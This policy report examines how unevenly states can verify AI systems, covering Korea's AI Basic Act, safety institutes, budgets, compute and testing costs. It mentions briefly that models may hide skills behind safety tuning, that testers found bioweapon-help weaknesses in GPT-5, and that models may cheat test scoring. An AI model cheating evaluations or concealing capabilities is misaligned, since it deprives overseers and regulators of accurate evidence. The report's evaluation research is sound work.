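# Unequal national capacity to verify AI systems, and the risks of relying on foreign assessments

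## What it takes to verify an AI system, and who does it

Verification capacity is a state's ability to find out for itself whether claims about an artificial intelligence (AI) system are true and whether the system complies with the state's law. Countries differ widely in this capacity. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and a handful of government laboratories can test those models in depth. Most other countries have little verification capacity, yet many have passed or are drafting laws that apply to the same models.

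South Korea illustrates the difficulty. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), made it the first country with formal safety requirements for frontier systems, the most advanced models of their day. The Act applies to systems from anywhere in the world if they affect users or markets in Korea, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. One tier covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, a rough gauge of a model's scale). Their operators may have to carry out a risk management plan over the system's whole life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

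Suppose such a report arrives from California, saying that the developer tested the model for help with cyberattacks and judged the remaining risk acceptable. An official in Seoul can check that the document covers every heading in the decree. To find out whether its claims are true, she would need access to the model, colleagues who know how to test it, and some reason for the developer to let them. She is unlikely to get any practice on a domestic case first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists Korea among the places where, on published estimates, no locally headquartered developer had trained a model past the 10²⁶ mark by 30 July 2026. Korea's threshold is the same, so this tier of the Act currently applies only to foreign companies.

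*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, predicts that very few models will ever meet the threshold. The ministry is also generally putting off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The problem may therefore be mostly theoretical for models above the threshold, but it also arises in the Act's tier for "high-impact" AI, which covers ten fields, including health care, hiring and lending. Each company decides for itself whether its service belongs in that tier, and can ask the ministry if unsure. By September 2026 the ministry had received only about ten such requests, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유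 없다”* (2026). Perhaps the classification is easy, or perhaps companies would rather not ask, but a ministry that cannot check for itself cannot tell which.

### Three questions that an assessor may ask

An assessment is any structured check of an AI system against a stated question, standard or law. The word takes in laboratory tests, audits of a company's procedures and the plain reading of documents. An evaluation is narrower: the assessor runs tests on the model, or on a product that contains it. People commission these checks to settle three quite different questions:

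1. What is the model capable of? Could it, for example, help an amateur break into a hospital's network?
2. Does the product meet domestic law?
3. Are the developer's own safety claims true?

An assessment of a model's capabilities seldom settles whether it complies with the law, or vice versa. A model that is alarmingly good at hacking breaks no law in a country whose statutes do not mention hacking skill, while a harmless image generator may break the Korean rule on labelling AI output. A model's capabilities are largely the same in Seoul and Nairobi (language is the main exception), so the results of a foreign capability test may apply locally. But compliance depends on local statutes and on how local people use the product, and a foreign laboratory has usually examined neither.

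The dispute over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, centred on legal demands and company promises. In January 2026 it emerged that users could make Grok sexualise photographs of women and children with simple text prompts. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices demanding stronger safeguards to xAI and X Corp., the affiliated social media company, but their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse (Michigan Public, 2026). The regulator then blocked Grok until effective safeguards were in place, as Indonesia had already done. Indonesia restored access "conditionally" on 1 February, after X gave a written commitment, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The official in charge said the authorities would test and verify X's claims and suspend the service again if they found violations (Business Today, *Indonesia restores access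 to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval*, 2026).

The simplest checks of a developer's claims take staff, some accounts on the service and a list of prompts, which most ministries could manage. Those resources would not let a ministry find out whether the developer's next model can plan an intrusion into the electricity grid.

### The steps of an assessment

Someone first has to define the harm specifically enough to test. Evaluators can test whether a person with no training can use a system to run a phishing campaign in Kiswahili, but they can't test a question as broad as "Is it safe?" In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, the French institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of money and time to start from the decision their work will inform, by asking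 who will use the result and which result would change what those users do next.

The assessors then choose or build tests. They often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Where no benchmark fits, they write their own tasks, as Kenya's institute did for fraud, phishing and impersonation in a 2025 joint exercise. They must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system, including its filters, tools and users. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems, recommending realistic test environments and representative data. A regulator enforcing a consumer law will generally care about the whole system.

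Next, evaluators need access to the model, which comes in several degrees described below, and then they run the tests. Running them is difficult because results depend on settings such as how long the model may reason. Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model unless they agree on the settings beforehand. Results also depend on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and tools until the model performs about as well as it can. A model that fails a hurried test may do better for a criminal who spends a month on elicitation.

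Evaluators then score the answers using fixed rules, human judges or another language model. Automated grading is cheap, but its reliability varies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the 2025 exercise. Finally, evaluators report the results. Canada's institute argues that they should be open about the purpose and method of an evaluation but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as chemical or biological test sets and the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. This exception is sensible, but it means that on the most dangerous subjects a foreign reader may get the method and the conclusion without the means to repeat the test.

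Last, someone acts on the result by demanding a change, blocking the product, imposing a fine, or deciding that no action is needed. Technical skill is of little use at this stage, and the testers often have no say in the decision.

### Degrees of access

An assessor with the least access works from documents alone. With black-box access, the assessor can give the model inputs and see its outputs, as any customer can. White-box access extends to the model's internals, meaning its numerical parameters and its activity as it computes an answer. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about auditing, argue that black-box access is not enough to evaluate many safety properties rigorously, though they add that this depends on the property. It is plainly enough to test whether a model produces sexualised images. Adan and colleagues cite AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that sets open-ended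 querying as the minimum and treats access to internals as the ideal. The standard also requires adequate computing power, enough time, and freedom over methods and conclusions.

An assessment also depends on whether the assessor sees the model before or after safety tuning, and on whether testing happens before release. Safety tuning is later training in which a developer teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. An assessor who sees only the tuned version cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to show it, and a cleverer prompt may get past a refusal. Pre-deployment access, permission to test a model before its release, lets a finding influence the release. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined documented access to unreleased versions or to the internals of proprietary systems, so their evidence came after the developer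 had already decided to release the model.

Developers mostly decide who gets which kind of access, but governments can overrule them. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean official for AI strategy, recalled a June 2026 US export control on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and warned that such controls could return at any time.

### Who does the assessing

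Developers test their own models first and with the fullest access, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result, which is why others test the models too. Private companies and non-profit groups do similar work from outside, usually on terms the developer sets. Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who probe models without such terms risk losing access or facing legal threats. They call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep doing so over time. This demanding definition is also useful for states, because a ministry that borrows testers for one project will lack the expertise to assess the next model.

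Accredited certifiers use an older method called conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets legal or technical requirements. They compare the product with a written standard and issue a certificate. The method depends on having a standard that covers what matters. Sector regulators, such as those for medicines, banking or broadcasting, have legal powers and know their field, but they deal with hospitals, banks and platforms, and seldom with the developer of the underlying model. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

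The newest actors are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023 and renamed both in 2025; the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions that have set up an institute or something similar. The institutes mainly test models, do safety research and share what they learn.

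Ten of these bodies form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Its members are:

- CAISI for the United States and the AI Security Institute for the United Kingdom
- the European Union's AI Office, and INESIA for France
- the institutes of Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea

Neither China nor India is a member, although India has an institute. Members founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name at a meeting in San Diego a year later, when Britain also became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is more accurate because members compare methods and run some tests jointly but do not inspect anybody.

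Most institutes lack enforcement powers. CAISI tests models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI under voluntary agreements, and testing under President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models is also voluntary. The EU's AI Office is the chief exception. It can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 guest post on an OECD site. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had created almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings.

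### Which states can verify, and which cannot

The United States and China lead in AI because nearly all frontier developers are there. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making affects how companies deploy models. They list twenty: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

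The group is mixed. Britain has no frontier developer by this definition but has one of the world's strongest testing institutes, so a country can evidently learn to test systems it does not build, though few have spent what that takes. Kenya is a middle power by position but a lower-middle-income country, and the only African member of the Network. Its institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power, and the Network's published exercises contain no record of it running a model itself. The same is true of Canada, so income does not explain everything. Still, most lower-income countries have less capacity than Kenya. Adan and colleagues found no African project with all three of the things that Kenya's institute would need to work independently. They describe a usual division of labour in which Africans supply data, languages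 and ideas for tests while institutions elsewhere control the computers and the scoring rules.

A state with a law to apply and no frontier developer at home has three options. It can build its own verification capacity. It can rely on others, using a foreign authority's assessment as evidence while remaining responsible for its own decision. Or it can leave the law under-enforced, so that breaches go undetected, unproved or unpunished. In Korea the argument over the first two is already public. In Segye Ilbo's *'AI 감속'에 복잡해진 한국 셈법… 기회냐 새 장벽이냐*, the head of AI research at the software company Konan Technology warns that a country that fails to build up the means of verification will end up buying other people's results. Governments arrive at under-enforcement, which few would announce as a choice, by passing a law and then neither building the capacity to check compliance nor finding a foreign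 assessment that shows whether a system complies.

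## Why assessment expertise is concentrated in a few states

A government that wants to test frontier models needs money, people with rare skills, computing power and, for the most serious risks, secret knowledge about weapons and cyber operations. A parliament can approve the money quickly, but the other resources take longer to acquire, and some countries may never obtain the secret knowledge.

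### Money

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares what several governments have set aside for AI safety. It lists about $82 million for the American institute for 2025, $65 million for the British, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for the Canadian. The initial allocations are about $7 million in Brazil and about $2 million in India, roughly a fortieth of the American figure.

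The sums are of different kinds, though. Dias's notes trace the American figure to a budget request for the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress can approve less than requested. *AI oversight*, a column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, puts the American budget at just $10 million a year. For the other institutes, the notes cite a paper from October 2024, so those figures cannot be actual spending in 2025. When Canada launched its institute in November 2024, the government promised C$50 million over five years. That converts to roughly the sum in Dias's comparison, so the Canadian figure probably covers five years. The Indian and Brazilian sums are for "trust and safety", which may cover more than testing.

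For Britain, Mint gives an annual budget of about £66 million, which is well over $80 million at recent exchange rates, and a grant of £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year the grant would last between three and four years, so it is probably a multi-year settlement. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say what period the money covers. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the money was in the Budget.

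If the lower American figure is right and the Canadian figure covers five years, the United States spends about $10 million a year and Canada about $7 million, close to Brazil's initial allocation. Britain and the EU would then be the outliers, and national wealth alone would not explain the differences in spending. India spends the least on any reading of the figures. It is also ChatGPT's second-largest market, with 16 per cent of visitors, and Brazil is third with 5.8 per cent, according to a marketing firm's figures quoted by Dias.

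Budgets are easier to find than staff numbers, but Britain's science department reports in its annual accounts (DSIT, 2026) that its institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. The table below shows each body's reported budget alongside its mandate and its part in the Network's three published joint tests, as Adan and colleagues coded them. A dash marks a body missing from Dias's comparison.

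| Body | Reported money | Mandate and resources | Ran models in the joint tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $65m in Dias; £66m a year in Mint; £120m more from HM Treasury | Testing and research; over 100 technical staff; cannot compel access | Yes, as a leader |
| United States | $82m requested, in Dias; $10m a year in Mint | Testing under voluntary agreements | Yes, as a leader of the 2024 pilot |
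| EU AI Office | $51m | Can demand information and impose sanctions | Yes |
| Canada | $36.5m, probably over five years | Testing, research, exchange of methods | No record |
| Brazil | $7m for trust and safety | Outside the Network | Not a member |
| India | $2m for trust and safety | Outside the Network | Not a member |
| Singapore | – | Testing, research, exchange of methods; has its own testing platform | Yes, as a leader |
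| Australia | – | Testing, research, exchange of methods | Yes |
| Japan | – | Testing, research, exchange of methods | Yes |
| South Korea | – | Testing, research, exchange of methods | Yes |
| Kenya | – | Permanent team and multi-year mandate; no dedicated computing power on record | No record |

Money explains some but not all of the last column. The EU has a large budget but a modest role in the tests, while Singapore has led or jointly led all three.

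### Skilled people

Assessing AI systems requires several professions. According to Dias, testing a model directly requires expertise in machine learning, programming and statistics, while studying a system's effects on the people around it requires sociologists, historians or economists. Assessing a medical tool also requires doctors, and checking whether a system complies with the law requires lawyers.

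Poorer countries have many of the kinds of workers needed to assess AI systems. For example, when Indian researchers rebuilt an American test of social bias for their own country, they checked the question templates by hand, hired annotators, translated the material into seven languages and devised new metrics. People with years of practice in elicitation are scarcer, and the natural place to get that practice is a company that builds large models.

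Equipment may have little to do with why assessment expertise is concentrated in a few states. Adan and colleagues examined an ultrasound study in which hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans of unborn babies. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions are co-authors for collecting the images, but a team in Barcelona designed the evaluation and did the analysis. The team used a single consumer-grade graphics card, which any of the hospitals could have bought. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

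Assessment skills do not spread easily because training is expensive, courses are few, and skilled people emigrate for better pay. Certification bodies in many developing countries cannot afford to add AI to their work. Demand for assessors also seems limited. One of the people Dias interviewed said that in the Global South, mainly companies with international clients pay for assessments, because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Dias suspects this is partly due to a shortage of local developers who might buy voluntary assessments. This evidence comes from interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, so it records their experience and does not measure how talent is distributed.

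In Britain, by contrast, AI assessment already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An evaluator who leaves the government institute can find similar work without leaving the country, which makes the career less risky.

### Computing power

Computing power is the most unevenly distributed of all. Dias reports, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that China has 15 per cent. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. India and South Africa are among them, but regulators do not necessarily have access to the chips in their countries' data centres.

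These figures are a better guide to who can train a frontier model than to who can test one, because testing can take far less computation. Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time. Even if every GPU ran without pause at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's A100, a common chip at the time, the total would be 19,500 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10²² operations. That is less than one four-thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model into the top tier of South Korea's Act.

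Smaller jobs need far less computing. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that works on speech recognition, used about 20 GPU-hours to study how results improve with more data. An official who tests a commercial model through its ordinary interface needs no GPUs, since the model runs on the developer's machines and the official pays by the query.

HELM, however, is an old benchmark that uses questions a model answers once. Evaluators now also give models long tasks, such as working through a computer network towards a target, and a model may get further with more computing power. Britain's institute has warned that cheap tests can understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A shortage of computing power therefore matters a great deal when judging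 a model's hacking ability, though little when checking for sexualised images. A poorly funded laboratory may run the hacking test correctly and still conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Testers also need lasting access to computing power, because developers release new versions of their models every few months and testers must repeat their work. Adan and colleagues found that one African benchmark ran on free credits from two providers and another on credits from five, each with its own application and expiry date. They also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work. Providers charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency can shrink a testing programme halfway through the year.

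### Classified knowledge

To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator has to know where amateurs usually fail. Defence laboratories and intelligence services hold much of that knowledge, along with much of what is known about state hackers' methods, and governments guard both closely. According to a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, government institutes have national-security information that AI companies lack, which gives even a well-equipped developer a reason to want them as testers. Since June 2026 the United States has run a classified benchmarking process alongside the work of CAISI.

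No country can buy this knowledge on the open market. It has to build the knowledge up over decades of weapons research or receive it from allies. Britain does both, and Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, calls the partnership with Washington "very robust" because of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Membership alone is not enough. Canada is a member but has no record of running a model in the Network's tests, and New Zealand is not in the Network.

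Classified knowledge matters for only some questions, though. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in whether models can copy themselves and operate on their own, and Apollo Research in London looks for deception. Both are private bodies working on problems to which defence ministries have no classified answers. A state without such knowledge can do useful work on these problems, and on fraud, discrimination or the treatment of children.

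### How Britain built its institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and hired researchers from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Although it paid them less than private companies would have, Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it brought top technical people into government. They do not explain why people accepted lower pay, but the chance to examine models that almost nobody outside the companies had seen must have been part of the attraction.

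Bradley attributes the institute's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. He is not a neutral source, but the record fits his account. The institute is a directorate of the science department, so ministers could create it without passing a law. It had no licences to issue or fines to collect, so it could spend its time on research. In February 2025, when it took its present name, the science secretary Peter Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the government's economic plans for AI depended on dealing with the risks. He also placed the work under national security, which gives its budget firmer support than a summit communiqué would.

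According to DSIT, by March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. It had also released Inspect, a free platform for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use. DSIT calls the institute the world's leading government capability of its kind. This is weak evidence because the institute is part of the department, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has also called the work "world-leading".

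Britain is an imperfect example of a country without a developer. Google DeepMind has an American parent, but the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* notes that London houses its head office and large offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. A researcher could move from a frontier laboratory to the civil service without relocating, which is possible in few other capitals. Chile or Nigeria could copy the political backing, the independence from day-to-day regulation and, with some difficulty, the salaries, but they would have to recruit from abroad.

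Singapore may be the better model for them. It has no frontier developer either, yet it led the Network's 2025 exercise on languages, ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform, and wrote the annotation guide and the tool for calculating scores. Adan and colleagues also record it as a joint leader of the 2024 pilot, with the United States and Britain, and of a later 2025 exercise on AI agents, with Britain. Singapore became a leader by getting very good at a few kinds of test that bigger countries had neglected. It has not shown that it can do all the assessment work Britain does, though it may not need to.

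### How access brings more access

The British case also shows why the leading institutes tend to stay ahead. Hiring from the laboratories helped build trust with the companies, according to the CEPA commentary, and the companies then let the institute see models before release. With this early access, the institute's testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its 2025 release that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. When Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous for general release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week.

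Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the commentary, was on a Google fellowship, and Google is one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Her account is generous to everyone involved, but the sequence is plausible. A company benefits more from a tester who finds real faults than from one who needs the model explained, so it gives its next model to the tester who finds faults.

Success has also brought in resources. The new money in the 2026 Budget went to an institute that already had results. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

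That kind of help can make an evaluator less independent. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as controlling its own infrastructure only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will, and they rate company credits as partial control at best. They also cite research on how scientists who depend on industry resources face pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access, even when nobody censors them. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share a model, and in 2026 it lost its early access for 17 days after a request from the White House. It has published unwelcome findings about every model it has tested, which is evidence against such pressure, but outsiders cannot know what a more independent institute would have published.

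Institutes outside the leading group build less expertise because they get less practice. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, four institutes other than the leaders contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya was the only one of the four that ran no models. A leading institute ran Kenya's tasks for it. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but the staff who ran the models got the practice in elicitation. Adan and colleagues note that the documents don't show whether Kenya chose this role.

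Open-weight models weaken this mechanism because anyone can download their parameters and test them without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A state that can accept a lag of about half a year can therefore practise on models close to the frontier, with full access to their internals, if it has the staff and can rent the chips.

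### China's own assessors

China has frontier developers, the second-largest share of computing power and its own assessment bodies, which it organises differently from Britain. Much of the writing on AI institutes concerns the Network, which can leave the impression that only Western countries and their partners assess AI.

China's regulatory assessments began before the institutes were set up. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. A technical standard sets out how companies should test their models with large banks of questions, many about forbidden content. Chinese officials can therefore require an assessment before a product is released, which the British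 institute cannot. But testing whether a chatbot avoids banned political topics reveals little about whether it can hack into a power station.

For frontier risks, China has a body that Dias lists as the China AI Development and Safety Network. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no large central laboratory like the one in London. The Shanghai laboratory has published its own tests of dangerous capabilities. It also develops models, so it has an interest in the industry it assesses. Former DeepMind staff who work as assessors in Britain have a similar interest, but the Shanghai laboratory both develops and assesses models.

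Chinese assessors took no part in the Network's three published exercises, so neither side has had to reconcile its methods with the other's. Bradley can imagine Britain warning China about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that could help to build a biological weapon. But for less alarming risks, a ministry in Nairobi or Brasília that receives one assessment from Beijing and another from London has no joint exercise it can use to judge how comparable they are.

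## What it costs to build national testing from scratch

A ministry that does not want to choose between an assessment from Beijing and one from London can try to make its own, at a yearly cost of F + Km + L. F is the fixed cost of staff, software, secure facilities and test design, which stays the same however many models its laboratory tests. K is the number of models tested in a year, and m is the additional cost of testing each one. L is the cost of work specific to the country's languages, laws and uses of AI.

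Evaluators publish prices for parts of m and F but rarely for L, and most of these prices cover only the fees for running a model.

### Running the tests

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates the total cost of HELM, the 2022 benchmark described above, at roughly $100,000, or a little over $3,000 a model. Many current tests involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, and every step costs money. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or about $4,400 a model.

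The price varies enormously with the benchmark, the model and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Hugging Face collected these prices in April 2026 for putting one agent through one benchmark once:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Solves 338 scientific coding problems | $0.12 to $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 faults in software | $4 to $1,600 |
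| GAIA | Carries out an assistant's tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Newcomers can easily overpay. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40 per cent of tasks right, while another that cost $171 got 42 per cent. An institute with no experience of scaffolds may well pick the more expensive one, so a lack of skill raises m as well as F.

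Testing an agent once is also not enough, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when evaluators required consistent success over eight runs. Running Kapoor and colleagues' entire exercise eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that a single attempt at a cyber task cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens, the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 71 such tasks with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, the set would cost about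 $3,600 per model.

Longer tasks cost more to test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI's most expensive attempts cost at most $1.20 per million tokens. At that rate, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200, and testing a model on fifty such tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost $300,000.

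AISI has since quantified its warning that cheap tests understate cyber risk. When it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the longest cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from one that would take a skilled person about two hours to one that would take about 14. Each doubling of the limit raises the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain costs more than the last.

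For some questions, though, extra spending adds almost nothing. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million, and the score rose by about 0.3 of a point. A health ministry can probably check a chatbot's medical answers cheaply, even if cyber defence agencies have to spend much more on their tests.

None of these prices includes much human labour. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares security agents by cost, counts fees for models and paid data services but leaves out servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved in evaluating a new model. Staff first set up access to the model, choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The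 runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people must check runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Designing the tests

Somebody also has to write the tasks and measure how well people do on them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, so that it can express a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete. RE-Bench, METR's benchmark for AI research, uses 71 attempts by experts, with a limit of eight hours on each task. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. An institute pays for this once per benchmark, however many models it tests, so the cost is part of F.

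Biology is the most expensive field. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a biology benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and that a large enough "uplift study", which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help, costs millions. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows why, with 153 participants and 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. If everyone attended every session, the participants alone put in nearly 24,000 hours, about a dozen years of full-time work.

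Such studies also need laboratories and participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to insert genetic material into bacteria, make the bacteria produce a small protein and confirm the result by mass spectrometry. None of them had done such work before. A country without a comparable laboratory would have to rent or build one.

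A new institute can avoid some of these costs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) lists data, expertise and access to classified information among the things evaluation developers may need, but notes that much of the work on biological risk requires no security clearance. A test can measure how well a model helps with harmless procedures, such as finding out why an experiment failed. An institute that starts with such tests does not have to pay for secure facilities, although it learns less about actual weapons.

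Renting equipment adds to F if the institute wants to run open-weight models itself. According to Dias, renting a GPU on Google's cloud service costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 a month for the strongest, or $768,000 a year.

The cost of local testing is harder to estimate. The Indian team that rebuilt an American bias test, described above, covered seven languages in a country with 22 official ones. Data protection laws can also raise the cost. Dias reports that AICE Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya, had to keep data on local devices and use blockchain encryption to comply with the region's laws while assessing AI safety. Anonymising the data might have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost, but the laws did not allow that option. Studies of how a system affects its users need interviews, informed consent and sometimes psychological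 support for interviewees. No foreign institute is likely to do this work, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends combining standardised tests with customised ones for this reason.

### How quickly results age

An institute has to keep paying these costs because new models come out so often. In September 2026 alone, three companies released or announced four leading models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026), and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

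If an institute had access to each model on the day it was announced and worked as fast as METR, taking two weeks per model, a single team testing one model at a time would have finished the fourth in late October. Even METR does not keep up. When it updated its list in May 2026, it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Its later paper on when agents become more expensive than people left out three newer models, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

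Slow studies are the most likely to be outdated by the time they are published. The biology trial with 153 participants ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the trial could not test them. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (METR, 2026), written by one of the trial's researchers, concludes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

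Last year's results remain true of last year's model, and a ministry whose hospitals still use that model needs them. But tests become too easy for newer models. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* already describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of it. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks in the set nearly every time. SecureBio expects a benchmark to last a few generations of models. An institute therefore has to keep designing harder tests, which is why F is a yearly cost.

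*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold annually. A poor country could therefore save money by waiting a year to run today's expensive tests. But by then criminals could afford the same capability, so the tests would come too late to serve as a warning.

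### Ten states, separately or together

Suppose that N states each want to test the same models. If each builds its own programme, together they pay:

N(F + Km + L)

If they pool the common part, they pay for F and Km only once. Each state still does its own local work, and it should also spend something, c, on checking the shared results before it relies on them. Together they then pay:

F + Km + N(L + c)

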